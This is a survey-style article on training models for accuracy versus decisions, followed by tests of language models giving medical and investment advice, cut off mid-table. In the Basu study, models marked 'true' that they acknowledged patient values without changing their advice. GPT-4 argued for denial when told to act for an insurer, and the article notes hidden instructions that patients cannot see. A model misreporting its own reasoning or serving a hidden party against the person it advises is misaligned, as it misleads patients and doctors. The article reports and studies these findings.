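Adjustment after training gave a lower weighted loss every time, even though weighted training was designed to minimize that loss. For every condition except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment after training had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training. For pneumonia, adjustment gave the lower loss in every run and at every stage of training. The result was the same when the researchers weighted each disease by its rarity, a common way to stop a model from neglecting rare conditions.

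The gains in utility were smaller. Cardiomegaly and infiltration showed no gain on average, so either method would have served a patient who saw only the final label equally well. The gain for pneumonia was about 6%, but it is based on few patients. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, and at that rate the test set contained only about 55 cases, each heavily weighted. The figures are also each run's best result on the test images at any point in training, which makes both methods look better than they are.

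A developer still has to take the client's weights into account. For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the accurate model without any adjustment, and it did clearly worse than weighted training. For example, the unadjusted model would label the X-ray with a 3% chance of pneumonia "no finding", which is probably correct but is the wrong label for someone who thinks a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

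### Why heavy weights can hinder learning

Autor and colleagues explain their result by separating how the model learns to tell images apart from how it learns which answer to give for each kind of image. The weights lead to the right answers for the client, but they can also reduce how much the loss falls when the model tells images apart.

For example, suppose the only labels are pneumonia and healthy. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the best output for an image with a 50% chance of pneumonia is 50%. With weights of 99 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy, the adjustment formula raises it to 99%. The formula gives 92% for an image with a 10% chance and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance, so the weights squeeze very different images into a narrow range near the top of the scale.

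Suppose that half the images have a 10% chance of pneumonia and half have a 90% chance, but the model can't yet distinguish them and gives every image a 50% chance. Learning to distinguish them would cut the ordinary loss by 53% but the weighted loss by only 31%. Training changes the model in whatever direction lowers the loss, so if both losses start at the same level, the weighted one pushes the model less strongly towards learning the features that separate the two kinds of image. If only pneumonia has any weight, the model can bring its loss to zero by calling every image pneumonia, without learning anything from the images. Multiplying all the weights by the same number would not help, because developers would normally compensate by making smaller changes at each step.

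This explanation works better for common conditions than for rare ones. If the two kinds of image had chances of 0.1% and 0.5%, distinguishing them would cut the ordinary loss by 3.6% and the weighted loss by 8.2%, so the weights would help here. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen learning at extreme probabilities. Most X-rays in their data probably had a very low chance of pneumonia, so something else may have contributed to the large gap for that disease.

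One possibility is that the weights made all the other diseases matter less, and learning to tell those apart may help a network recognise pneumonia too. This fits an earlier finding by three of the four researchers, who saw only small effects when the sole question was whether an image showed pneumonia. Another possibility is noise, because roughly 190 pneumonia images carried almost a quarter of the total weight in training, so chance features of a few patients could have had a large influence. The researchers doubt an explanation of this type because it implies that the accurate model should do better even without adjustment. But the unadjusted model could have done worse because nobody had applied the client's weights to it.

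The small effects with two labels suggest that the choice of method matters less for the patients with the 15% scan, who face a yes-or-no question. A 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues likewise concluded that accounting for the costs of errors matters more than whether this happens during training or afterwards. If both methods do equally well, adjusting afterwards is more practical because it needs only one model. Fairness research has also often favoured predicting without constraints first and then adjusting for other aims.

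### Training on the quality of the decision

The case for putting accuracy first assumes that the model can learn the probabilities reasonably well. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example where it can't. A driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on a number x, which sums up conditions such as the weather. The second road's cost follows a curve, but the model can only fit a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error fits the data well overall but makes the driver switch roads at x = 4, when the right place to switch is around x = 1. Another line fits much worse but puts the switch in the right place. Accuracy far from the switching point doesn't help the driver, because the better road there is obvious anyway.

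Decision-focused learning trains a model on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to. The usual measure is regret, which is how much worse the chosen option turns out to be than the best one. Suppose two routes take 10 and 12 minutes. A model that predicts 3 and 4 minutes is badly wrong, but the driver takes the faster route and has no regret. A model that predicts 11.2 and 11 minutes is much more accurate, but the driver takes the slower route and has a regret of two minutes.

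Regret is awkward to train on because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, so regret doesn't show which way to adjust the model. When the decision does switch, regret jumps. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) replaced regret with a loss called SPO+, which is never lower than regret and has no sudden jumps. They compared it with squared error on simulated trips across a 5 × 5 grid of junctions, where the cost of each of the 40 roads depended on five observed features. Both methods fitted straight lines, while the researchers made the true relationship increasingly curved. They ran 50 simulations for each setting.

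When the true relationship was straight or only slightly curved, the two methods did about equally well, with squared error slightly better if the data were noisy. As the curvature increased, SPO+ generally did best. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can follow curves, did about as well as SPO+ when it had 5,000 training examples, but almost always did worst with 100. A developer with plenty of data can therefore replace an overly simple model instead of changing the loss function, but one with little data may not have that choice.

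Theory supports this pattern. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved that if the type of model can represent the truth, estimating first and optimising afterwards does better than decision-focused training once there is enough data. Whatever level of regret a client wants to avoid, the chance of exceeding it is no higher. If the model can't represent the truth, decision-focused training does better. Liu explains that decision-focused training learns more slowly when the model can represent the truth because many different predictions lead to the same decision, so looking only at the decision discards information about how wrong each prediction was.

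The type of task alone does not determine whether training for the client's aims works better than training for accuracy. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Grigas (2021) reports that SPO+ performed well against ordinary prediction losses on portfolios and on classification with unequal costs, a task close to the X-ray problem. Autor and colleagues included costs differently, by weighting the labels, so their result is evidence against that method, not against every way of training for the client's aims.

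### A benchmark on seven problems

In a survey also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi and colleagues (2023) compared ten decision-focused methods with training for accuracy. They tuned each method separately and ran it ten times from different starting points. In most tests, both kinds of model passed their predictions to the same program, which chose the best option. The model trained for accuracy therefore benefited from a sensible decision rule, unlike the unadjusted model in the X-ray experiment.

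| Task | How training for accuracy compared |
|---|---|
| Routes on a small grid, costs following a straight line | Lowest regret of all the methods |
| The same grid, costs strongly curved | A decision-focused method did best |
| Routes across maps from the game *Warcraft II* | Worse than all eight decision-focused methods that the researchers could run |
| Simulated investment portfolios | Better than four decision-focused methods, but slightly worse than SPO+ unless returns followed a straight line |
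| Scheduling jobs by the next day's electricity price | Better than at least two decision-focused methods and worse than at least four |

It is hard to attribute the *Warcraft* result to an overly simple model, because the predictions came from a neural network that processed an image of the map. The difficulty of crossing each square depended on visible terrain such as water or woodland. Training for accuracy fell further behind decision-focused training as the maps grew from 12 × 12 squares to 30 × 30. Mandi and colleagues point out that a route across a larger map depends on more predictions, so the same average error is more likely to change the route somewhere. Decision-focused training may therefore help when a single choice combines hundreds of predictions, as a delivery plan does, whereas a patient deciding about one biopsy has only one probability to consider.

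Decision-focused training also takes longer. In the scheduling task, SPO+ and three other methods took almost 100 times as long to train as the accurate model, because the computer had to solve a new scheduling problem for every training example. Methods that mostly reused stored solutions were much faster. No method was best on every task, and some that did well on routes did very badly on portfolios.

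A more serious limitation for an investor is that most of these methods minimise average regret, which leaves out the client's risk tolerance. The portfolio test did limit risk, but it capped how much the portfolio's value could vary at the same level for everyone. An investor with less risk tolerance would need a lower cap, and a model trained for the original cap might no longer make its errors where they do little harm to the decision. Mandi and colleagues list risk-sensitive training and models that carry over from one decision to another among the unsolved problems.

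Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming Health Care Logistics with Low Cost AI* offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. It describes a system that helps Sierra Leone's government divide medicines among clinics. The developers used a form of weighted training, giving extra weight to the data that mattered most for the allocation decision. After a pilot in five districts, consumption of the allocated products rose by 19% in the areas using the system, which suggests that more medicine reached the people who needed it. But the pilot tested the whole system, including its better use of scarce data, so the training method's share of the increase is unknown.

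### Attempts to combine the two

Some recent methods try to keep the advantages of both approaches. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) used prediction error to guide early training, then gradually reduced its influence in favor of decision quality. They report lower regret and steadier training on three problems, including cases where one of the pure approaches did badly. Training in this order makes sense if Autor and colleagues are right that a model needs to learn the differences between cases before it learns what to do about them.

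Other researchers start from prediction error and remove the parts that can't affect the decision. Suppose an investor has to divide a fixed sum among several funds, and a model overestimates every fund's return by two percentage points. Correcting this error would not change which division looks best. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, derived a formula that filters out such errors and gives more weight to those that would change the decision most. The formula applies where a small change in the predictions leaves the same limits, such as a spending cap, in force. In most of their tests, the method led to better decisions than rival methods and needed less computation. They also stress that accuracy and good decisions do not inherently conflict.

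A model can also be trained to account for a client's caution. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) studies robust decisions, which protect against the worst outcome within a plausible range. In simulated transport problems, it compares a model trained using this cautious rule with one that applied the rule only after training. Training with the rule led to decisions that were as good or better, even though the predictions were less accurate. The two models did about equally well in smaller problems and when the model fitted the data, but the gap was clearer in larger problems and when the true relationship was curved. This is nearly the reverse of the X-ray result, but these models could only fit straight lines, whereas the X-ray network could learn much more complicated patterns.

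A developer choosing between the two methods can train one model for accuracy and another for the client's aims, adjust the first for those aims, and compare the models' decisions on new cases using the client's own losses. Comparing them on prediction error would favour the accurate model even if the other one helped the client more.

### One predictor for many clients

Training on the decision requires the developer to know the client's aims in advance, and a hospital can't train a new network for every patient. Gopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, studied when a single model, which they called an omnipredictor, can serve clients with many different loss functions.

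The definition begins with a set of possible loss functions and a set of rival decision rules, such as all rules based on a weighted sum of a patient's test results. Each client takes the model's probability p and chooses the action a with the lowest expected loss,

(1 − p) × loss(a, 0) + p × loss(a, 1)

where 0 means no disease and 1 means disease. The model is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function in the set,

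client's average loss with the model ≤ average loss with the best rival rule + ε

where ε is a small margin of error. The best rival may be different for each client. The patient who fears a missed tumour and the patient who fears surgery can then apply their thresholds of 5% and 40% to the same probabilities, and across many such decisions neither would do noticeably better with a rule from the rival set that someone had designed especially for them.

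This guarantee requires more than ordinary calibration. If a calibrated prediction of 15% covers some patients with a 5% chance and others with a 25% chance, a simple rule that separated them would give some clients better decisions. The original result therefore requires multicalibration, which roughly means calibration both overall and within every group that the rival rules can identify. This is less demanding than calibration for every possible combination of patient characteristics.

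The original theorem also requires the clients' loss functions to be bounded, to have no sudden jumps, and to be convex, meaning that each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the step before. Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration alone can fail for losses that are not convex. Later work allows non-convex losses if the model satisfies both ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy, a condition weaker than multicalibration under which the model's errors average to zero within each of many groups, or under each of many weightings of the patients. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes this work and extends it to more than two outcomes.

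The developer still has to decide which groups and weightings to check. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026), these depend on both the clients' loss functions and the rival rules. The guarantee therefore covers clients whose loss functions are in the chosen set, but may not cover other clients. It ensures only that the advice matches the rival rules, so it is of little use if they are all poor. Because it concerns average loss, an unusual patient could still get bad advice. It accounts for a client's risk tolerance only if the loss function already includes it.

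Many medical decisions involve more than two possible conditions, which makes full calibration much harder to check. A model that reports probabilities in steps of 10% could give 11 different reports for two possible diagnoses but 92,378 for ten, and a developer would need enough patients with each report to see whether it was right. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a less demanding standard called decision calibration, which requires the predictions to be indistinguishable from the true probabilities for a chosen set of decision-makers. If a patient in that set uses the predictions to estimate the average loss from a way of choosing treatments, the estimate should match the actual average loss.

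If the set includes every possible decision-maker, this is the same as full calibration and just as hard to achieve. Zhao and colleagues showed that it becomes practical when each person chooses among a limited number of actions, such as treating, testing or waiting, because the amount of data needed then grows at a manageable rate with the number of actions and diagnoses. Recalibrating existing neural networks this way led to better decisions than earlier recalibration methods did, both on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

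Decision calibration makes a model's probabilities trustworthy for these choices, but it doesn't make them informative. A model that gave every patient the average frequency of each skin disease would meet the standard perfectly but wouldn't help decide which patients needed a biopsy.

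## Tests of language models that advise on medical treatment

Most of the systems discussed so far report a score or a probability, which clients who know their own threshold can compare with it. A language model usually gives its advice in words and may recommend an operation without stating any probability. Nobody can tell from its billions of adjustable numbers how much weight the model gave to each risk and benefit, so researchers have to infer this by changing what they tell the model about the patient or by comparing its choices with people's.

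### One case, three perspectives

In an early test, Yu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the case of the 14-year-old boy whose parents ask about growth hormone. They presented the same facts three times and told it to answer once as the boy's doctor, once as the insurance company and once as his parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended the hormone when answering as a specialist but gave a scientifically grounded case for denying it when answering for an insurer. Because the medical facts were the same, a better forecast of the boy's growth would not have removed the difference.

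GPT-4 could evidently follow an instruction about whose interests to represent. This is useful to a patient whose doctor writes the instruction, but an insurer can also write one that neither the doctor nor the patient will see.

Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, then compared models' priorities with a doctor's. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the method, in which a model chooses which of two patients should come first. Kohane decided 200 such pairs alone and gave them to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Harvard Magazine reports that the models did well on the straightforward pairs but agreed with Kohane much less when both patients had urgent needs. When Kohane added examples of earlier decisions, GPT-4's choices moved closer to Kohane's and Claude's moved further away. The comparison used only one doctor's judgment,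 but the result was an early warning that showing a model someone's values may not make it follow them.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked five older models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of three physicians. GPT-4o was correct 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%, but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. Accuracy does not show this difference because it counts recommending unnecessary care and failing to recommend needed care as equal errors.

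Physicians judged what counted as "unnecessary" here. Patients in the bowel-screening survey accepted far more false alarms than professionals did, so some might welcome a model that tends to recommend extra care. Others would not, and the test gave the models no information about which kind of patient they were advising.

Tone also affected the models' answers. When the researchers rewrote patients' messages in more emotional language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points. Some rewrites may have changed medically relevant details, so the researchers also did a separate analysis of the cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In those cases, across all the kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8.

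### Telling a model what the patient wants

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how language models respond when the question includes the patient's values. The experiment used real case notes for two patients, one on chemotherapy and one with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu made 13 versions of each case, 12 with different statements of the patient's values and one with a note that the patient had stated no preference. One statement reads, "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." Others concern cost, length of life, natural remedies or how much the patient wants to decide for themselves. Four models answered each version once, for a total of 104 trials.

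Each model gave a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had decided in advance which way the rating should move.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement | Statements that moved the rating as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
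| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

A patient who says nothing about values would therefore get more aggressive advice from GPT-5.2 than from Claude or Gemini. The average shifts are between 13% and 27% of the four points that separate the ends of the scale. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its own index.)

Statements about risk tolerance had the largest effect, about 1.25 points on average, but the effect differed between models. A patient's willingness to take higher risks moved Claude's and Gemini's ratings by two points and GPT-5.2's by half a point. A wish for the safest option moved GPT-5.2's rating by 1.5 points and Claude's and Gemini's by half a point. This is partly because Claude and Gemini began at 2 and could fall by only one point, while GPT-5.2 began at 4 for the heart patient and could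 rise by only one.

For the same reason, dividing every shift by four makes the models look less responsive than they were. DeepSeek-R1's rating started at 3 and dropped to 1, the lowest possible rating, for the patient who wanted the safest option. When Claude's and Gemini's ratings did not shift as expected, they did not change at all. Gemini, for example, gave the same rating whether a patient valued quality of life over length of life or stated no preference.

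In every readable answer to a patient's statement, the model marked "true" for whether it had acknowledged the patient's values. This is weak evidence that the values affected the recommendation, because the instructions told the models to take them into account and the models only had to mark true or false. A doctor who sees such an assurance still has to check whether the patient's values changed the recommendation.

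Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the heart patient.

| Change to the instructions | Average shift | Statements that moved the rating as expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 points | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 0.58 points | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.92 points | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change for a patient with opposite values | 0.92 points | 4 of 8 |
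| Follow worked examples | 0.92 points | 4 of 8 |
| Send the advice to a second "ethics auditor" | 0.67 points | 4 of 8 |
| State the model's own default leanings first | 0.92 points | 5 of 8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gains were a quarter of a point and one more statement out of eight. The auditor could not improve the recommendation, because its suggestions were never fed back into it.

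The experiment is a small pilot in which each model answered each version once, so chance could account for some of the differences. Nobody checked the ratings against the recommended treatments, so a model might have switched from a scan to watchful waiting and still rated both as 3. It is also unclear how much the ratings should have changed, because a person with chest discomfort may need much the same first tests whatever their attitude to risk. The results are better evidence that models differ in their defaults and responses than that all of them respond too little.

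### Inferring values from choices

A model's choices may reveal more than its ratings of itself. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a test called ValuePrism from 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. One concerns a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want every treatment, and the doctor must either continue intensive care or take the baby off the ventilator and provide comfort care.

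The test uses four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Two physicians reviewed each case and its tags, which record whether each option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives a difference d for each value. The model for the choices is then

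log-odds of choosing the first option = w_A d_A + w_B d_B + w_N d_N + w_J d_J

where the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), p is the probability of choosing the first option, and each w is the weight that the decision-maker gives to a value.

Suppose the first option promotes beneficence but violates autonomy, while the second promotes autonomy and does not affect beneficence. The differences are +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. Someone with weights of 0.5 for beneficence and 0.1 for autonomy has log-odds of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of choosing the first option, or a 57% chance. In practice, the researchers see only the choices, so they compute the weights that best fit all 50 cases.

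The last step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Each share is proportional to exp(w/0.262), where w is the weight and 0.262 is the value that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. This magnifies differences between the weights, so in the example the share for beneficence would be 4.6 times the share for autonomy.

Twelve models answered each case ten times in January 2026, and 25 American physicians answered each case once. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a later OpenAI model that the researchers added in July.

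| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 69% | 13% | 6% |

Eight of the 12 models were within the range of distances from the pooled physicians that included 95% of individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%. All 12 gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, which matters more than the overall distance for a patient whose wishes differ from what a doctor would think best.

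The physicians' range is also a lenient standard because each physician made only 50 choices, which makes the individual profiles noisy and the range wider. A second analysis, which pulled the noisy profiles towards the group's average, put eight of the 12 models outside the range with a probability of at least 88%. Chandak and colleagues recruited the physicians mainly through academic hospitals, and other physicians might have chosen differently.

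The shares also depend on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, any two of them agreed on only 59% of tags. With the new tags, only half of the models kept the same top value, but the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same. The finding that GPT-5.2 chose less like these physicians than Gemini did is therefore more reliable than the finding that GPT-5.2 puts beneficence first. OpenAI paid for part of the research, and its GPT-5.2 was the model furthest from the physicians.

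### One consistent adviser for many patients

In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians. Removing the instruction to pick an option made little difference. The models' explanations covered both sides, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake, so a reader could easily think the model's decision had been closer than it was.

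Patients with the same condition and the same wishes should get the same advice, so consistency is not a fault in itself. The physicians' answers came from 25 people, and any one of them might also give the same answer ten times.

In a further test of three models, rewording the parts of a case that concerned values left the choice unchanged more than 91% of the time. Reversing one of those parts, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, changed the choice in 23% of trials. Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to values. But a patient could reasonably object that the advice stayed the same in the other 77%. The test can't show which reading is right because it had no standard for how many of the reversals should have changed the decision.

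A consistent model causes a different problem when a whole health system uses it, even if its values are ordinary. Suppose 1,000 patients face the same dilemma, and 600 would choose surgery if they decided by their own values. A model that always recommends surgery gives the other 400 the wrong advice. If the patients instead saw different doctors, 60% of whom always recommend surgery and 40% of whom always recommend against it, an average of 360 patients who want surgery and 160 who don't would get advice that suits them. That is 520 patients, compared with 600 for the single model, so varied advice is not better for patients if the variation is unrelated to what they want.

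When doctors differ, a patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can see another. A second opinion from the same model will almost always repeat the first, so the same 400 people keep getting advice that doesn't suit them. If the model favours the minority's choice, its advice doesn't suit the 600 in the majority. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model can spread its pattern of advice far more widely than any one opinionated doctor.

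One proposed remedy is to consult several models with different values. The 12 models differed about as much as the physicians did, so a panel of them could offer real alternatives. But someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their votes, and a majority vote would again give every patient the same answer. Showing patients the disagreement would avoid that problem. Another remedy is to steer one model towards each patient's values, which Basu tried with mixed results.

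### Deciding who gets a kidney

Organ allocation, unlike a biopsy decision, has no single patient as its client, so the standard has to be the public's values. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, most from 2024 and early 2025, on imaginary choices between two patients. The choices came from earlier studies with human participants.

When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with people in favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. Across the 14 choices in this experiment, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' own answers.

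The models differed more from people when one consideration had to be weighed against another. In a second experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and health. People generally put age first, but they could favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. No difference in the other attributes could outweigh the one each of these models put first. The models therefore had no exchange rate between attributes of the kind that a decision threshold contains, and their agreement with people on easy cases would not have revealed this.

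The researchers also offered the option of flipping a coin. People chose it fairly often, but the models hardly ever did, even when the researchers reworded it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

They then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was an option. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well. All four models began to flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

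This training taught the models the habits of a group rather than those of each person. A model also could not recover one person's preferences from a few examples of that person's decisions. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 did learn something from people's earlier choices. The kidney choices were much simpler than real allocation, which depends on medical compatibility, logistics and regulation.

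### Labels for a model's values

If a model's defaults are hard to change, a hospital could at least learn what they are before buying the model. In September 2025, Harvard Medical School, the journal *NEJM AI* and two other institutions held the RAISE conference on responsible AI in health care in Maine, according to the school's Center for Bioethics. A paper from the RAISE project proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to the nutrition labels on food.

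*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system that a hospital tuned to earn fees recommends a scan, while an insurer's system recommends waiting and perhaps physical therapy. Both recommendations are defensible, and the man can't tell from either one who tuned the system that made it.

The developer would state on the label whether the system favours a particular party, such as a hospital paid for each service. The label would also report results from tests on a large library of difficult cases, showing whether the system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, how it weighs autonomy against preventing harm, and how much priority it gives to saving resources. The label would separate decisions about money and scarce resources from decisions about what is best for one patient.

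Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would judge the same cases, so a label could show that a system's answers usually match insurers' judgments and rarely match patients'. The cases would not need a correct answer. In one, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses food supplements, and doctors must decide whether to tube-feed her against her will. Among clinicians, 47% favored respecting her autonomy and 53% favored preventing harm, and 14 language models were also divided.

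The existing tests could fill in only part of such a label. Basu's ratings are a prototype for the line on aggressive treatment, but they cover only two patients, and GPT-5.2 rated its own advice one point more aggressive for the heart patient than for the cancer patient. A label would need separate entries for different kinds of medicine, with ratings by clinicians. ValuePrism has many more cases and includes a comparison with physicians, but not with patients or insurers. A label could also go out of date quickly. In ValuePrism's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave autonomy twice the share that GPT-5.2 did, and the two models' usual choices differed in six of the 50 cases.

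Even a complete label would describe only what a system usually does. A patient also needs to know how much the advice will change once the system knows what they want, which Basu's index is meant to measure. Because an instruction can change the advice as much as it did in the case of the boy and the growth hormone, the tests would have to cover the product that a hospital installs, including its hidden instructions. The proposal also includes a log of what systems do in real use and new test cases from time to time, because the old ones will probably end up in developers' training data.

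### What prediction training can explain

Some explanations for the failures fit the test results better than others. But the tests examined only finished models, so they can't show for certain whether a failure came from learning to predict text or from the second stage of training, which rewards answers that people prefer.

A model trained to predict medical records learns what doctors did, including what they did because of billing rules, time pressure or a poor understanding of the patient's wishes. The summary of the RAISE proposal gives this as a reason why larger collections of records will not solve the problem. The training target again differs from what people care about, and a more accurate model would copy the same habits more closely.

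The models' near-identical answers are harder to attribute to training on prediction. A model minimizes cross-entropy by reporting true probabilities, so one that perfectly predicted physicians' advice would split its answers 55 to 45 wherever physicians did. A second stage of training that rewards the preferred answer provides no such incentive to preserve the minority's view. The kidney experiment fits this explanation, because the additional training that brought models closer to people, and got them to flip coins at all, was next-word prediction on people's decisions.

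Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may also cause models to recommend too much care. That is plausible but untested, and a model could also have learned this in the first stage from web pages that tell readers to see a doctor. Basu likewise leaves open whether GPT-5.2's more aggressive advice for the heart patient came from its data or from human feedback. Neither explanation is needed for the change in GPT-4's advice about growth hormone, because GPT-4 was following its instructions. Researchers could separate the effects of the two stages by giving the same cases to one model before and after the second stage, but none of these studies did.

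## Tests of language models that advise on investments

In tests on investments, a client's stated risk tolerance has a very large effect on the portfolio that models recommend, often larger than such an uncertain answer justifies, while facts such as income have little effect. In the medical tests, by contrast, models sometimes acknowledged a patient's values without changing their advice.

Many people already ask for this kind of advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, cite industry surveys suggesting that over half of American and British adults have used language models for financial guidance. In June 2026 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts, according to Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*

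### The duty of suitability

The law requires professional investment advice to suit the client. In the European Union, the MiFID II rules require firms to ask about a client's knowledge and experience, finances (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance) before recommending anything. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of loyalty and care. The fiduciary duty also covers robo-advisers, which are automated services that choose a portfolio based on a client's answers to a short questionnaire. Ross and Lo (2026) stress in *One Size Fits None* that suitable advice must reflect both the client's risk tolerance and their risk capacity.

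*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites American guidance on automated advice from 2016 and 2017 and European guidelines from 2022. Regulators wrote these for questionnaires that use transparent rules to turn a client's answers into a portfolio. The European guidelines tell advisers to collect reliable information and check it for consistency. Bakshi and colleagues propose that suitability assessments also report how much the advice would change if the client answered again, but they do not claim that the law already requires this. Ross and Lo go further and call advice based on a single fact about the client unsuitable under the legal standard. Neither paper cites a court or regulator that has applied the standard to a language model.

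Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, propose building the duty into the software. Fiduciary duties exist because a client can't write a contract that covers everything an expert might do, and the same is true of instructions to a complex program. They suggest that a designer work through six steps:

1. Establish the context, such as investment advice, and its rules.
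2. Identify whose interests the system must serve.
3. Assess what those interests are.
4. Decide how to combine them if the system serves several people, such as a couple.
5. Check that the system is loyal to those interests.
6. Check that it meets the standard of care for that kind of work.

American trust law already partly defines the last step. Its prudent investor rule ties a trustee's duty of care to modern portfolio theory, the standard account of how to balance risk against return.

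The procedure doesn't specify how far a loyal system should obey the client. An adviser's duty of loyalty can mean following the client's directions or using discretion to serve the client's best interests. Benthall and Shekman mention legal scholars who favour the second reading for information platforms, because users can't understand or monitor everything such a system does.

They say that following their steps can't guarantee compliance, and the law on computerised fiduciaries was unsettled when they wrote. The third step is especially hard. A developer can train a model on people's choices or stated preferences, but the result is only a proxy for their interests and may be incomplete, the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. People may also want a fiduciary because they don't act in their own best interests, so their past behaviour can be a poor guide.

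### How much one answer decides

Ross and Lo tested whether language models use a client's whole profile. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependents, investment timeline and risk tolerance. They varied these facts almost independently so that they could separate the effect of each. GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 products, such as stock funds, government bonds and savings accounts.

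To infer what drove these portfolios, the researchers fitted a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the language model's advice from the client's facts. They used a random forest or a form of linear regression, whichever predicted better. If the surrogate predicts the advice well, each fact's weight in it shows roughly how much that fact influenced the language model. For GPT-4o, the surrogate accounted for 88% of the variation in stock advice between clients.

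The researchers scaled the weights to add up to 1 and measured their concentration by adding up their squares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

Here s₁ is the first fact's share of the weight, and k is the number of facts. The index would be 0.1 if ten facts were equally important, and 1 if one fact decided everything. For GPT-4o's advice on stocks, the index was 0.780. Risk tolerance had a share of 0.882, which contributes 0.778 when squared, so all the other facts together added only about 0.002.

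The paper reports that risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in most models' advice, while income had very little weight. Its detailed results show that the larger GPT-5.4 models relied on risk tolerance somewhat less than that.

| Model | Share of risk tolerance in advice on stocks | Share in advice on bonds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% |
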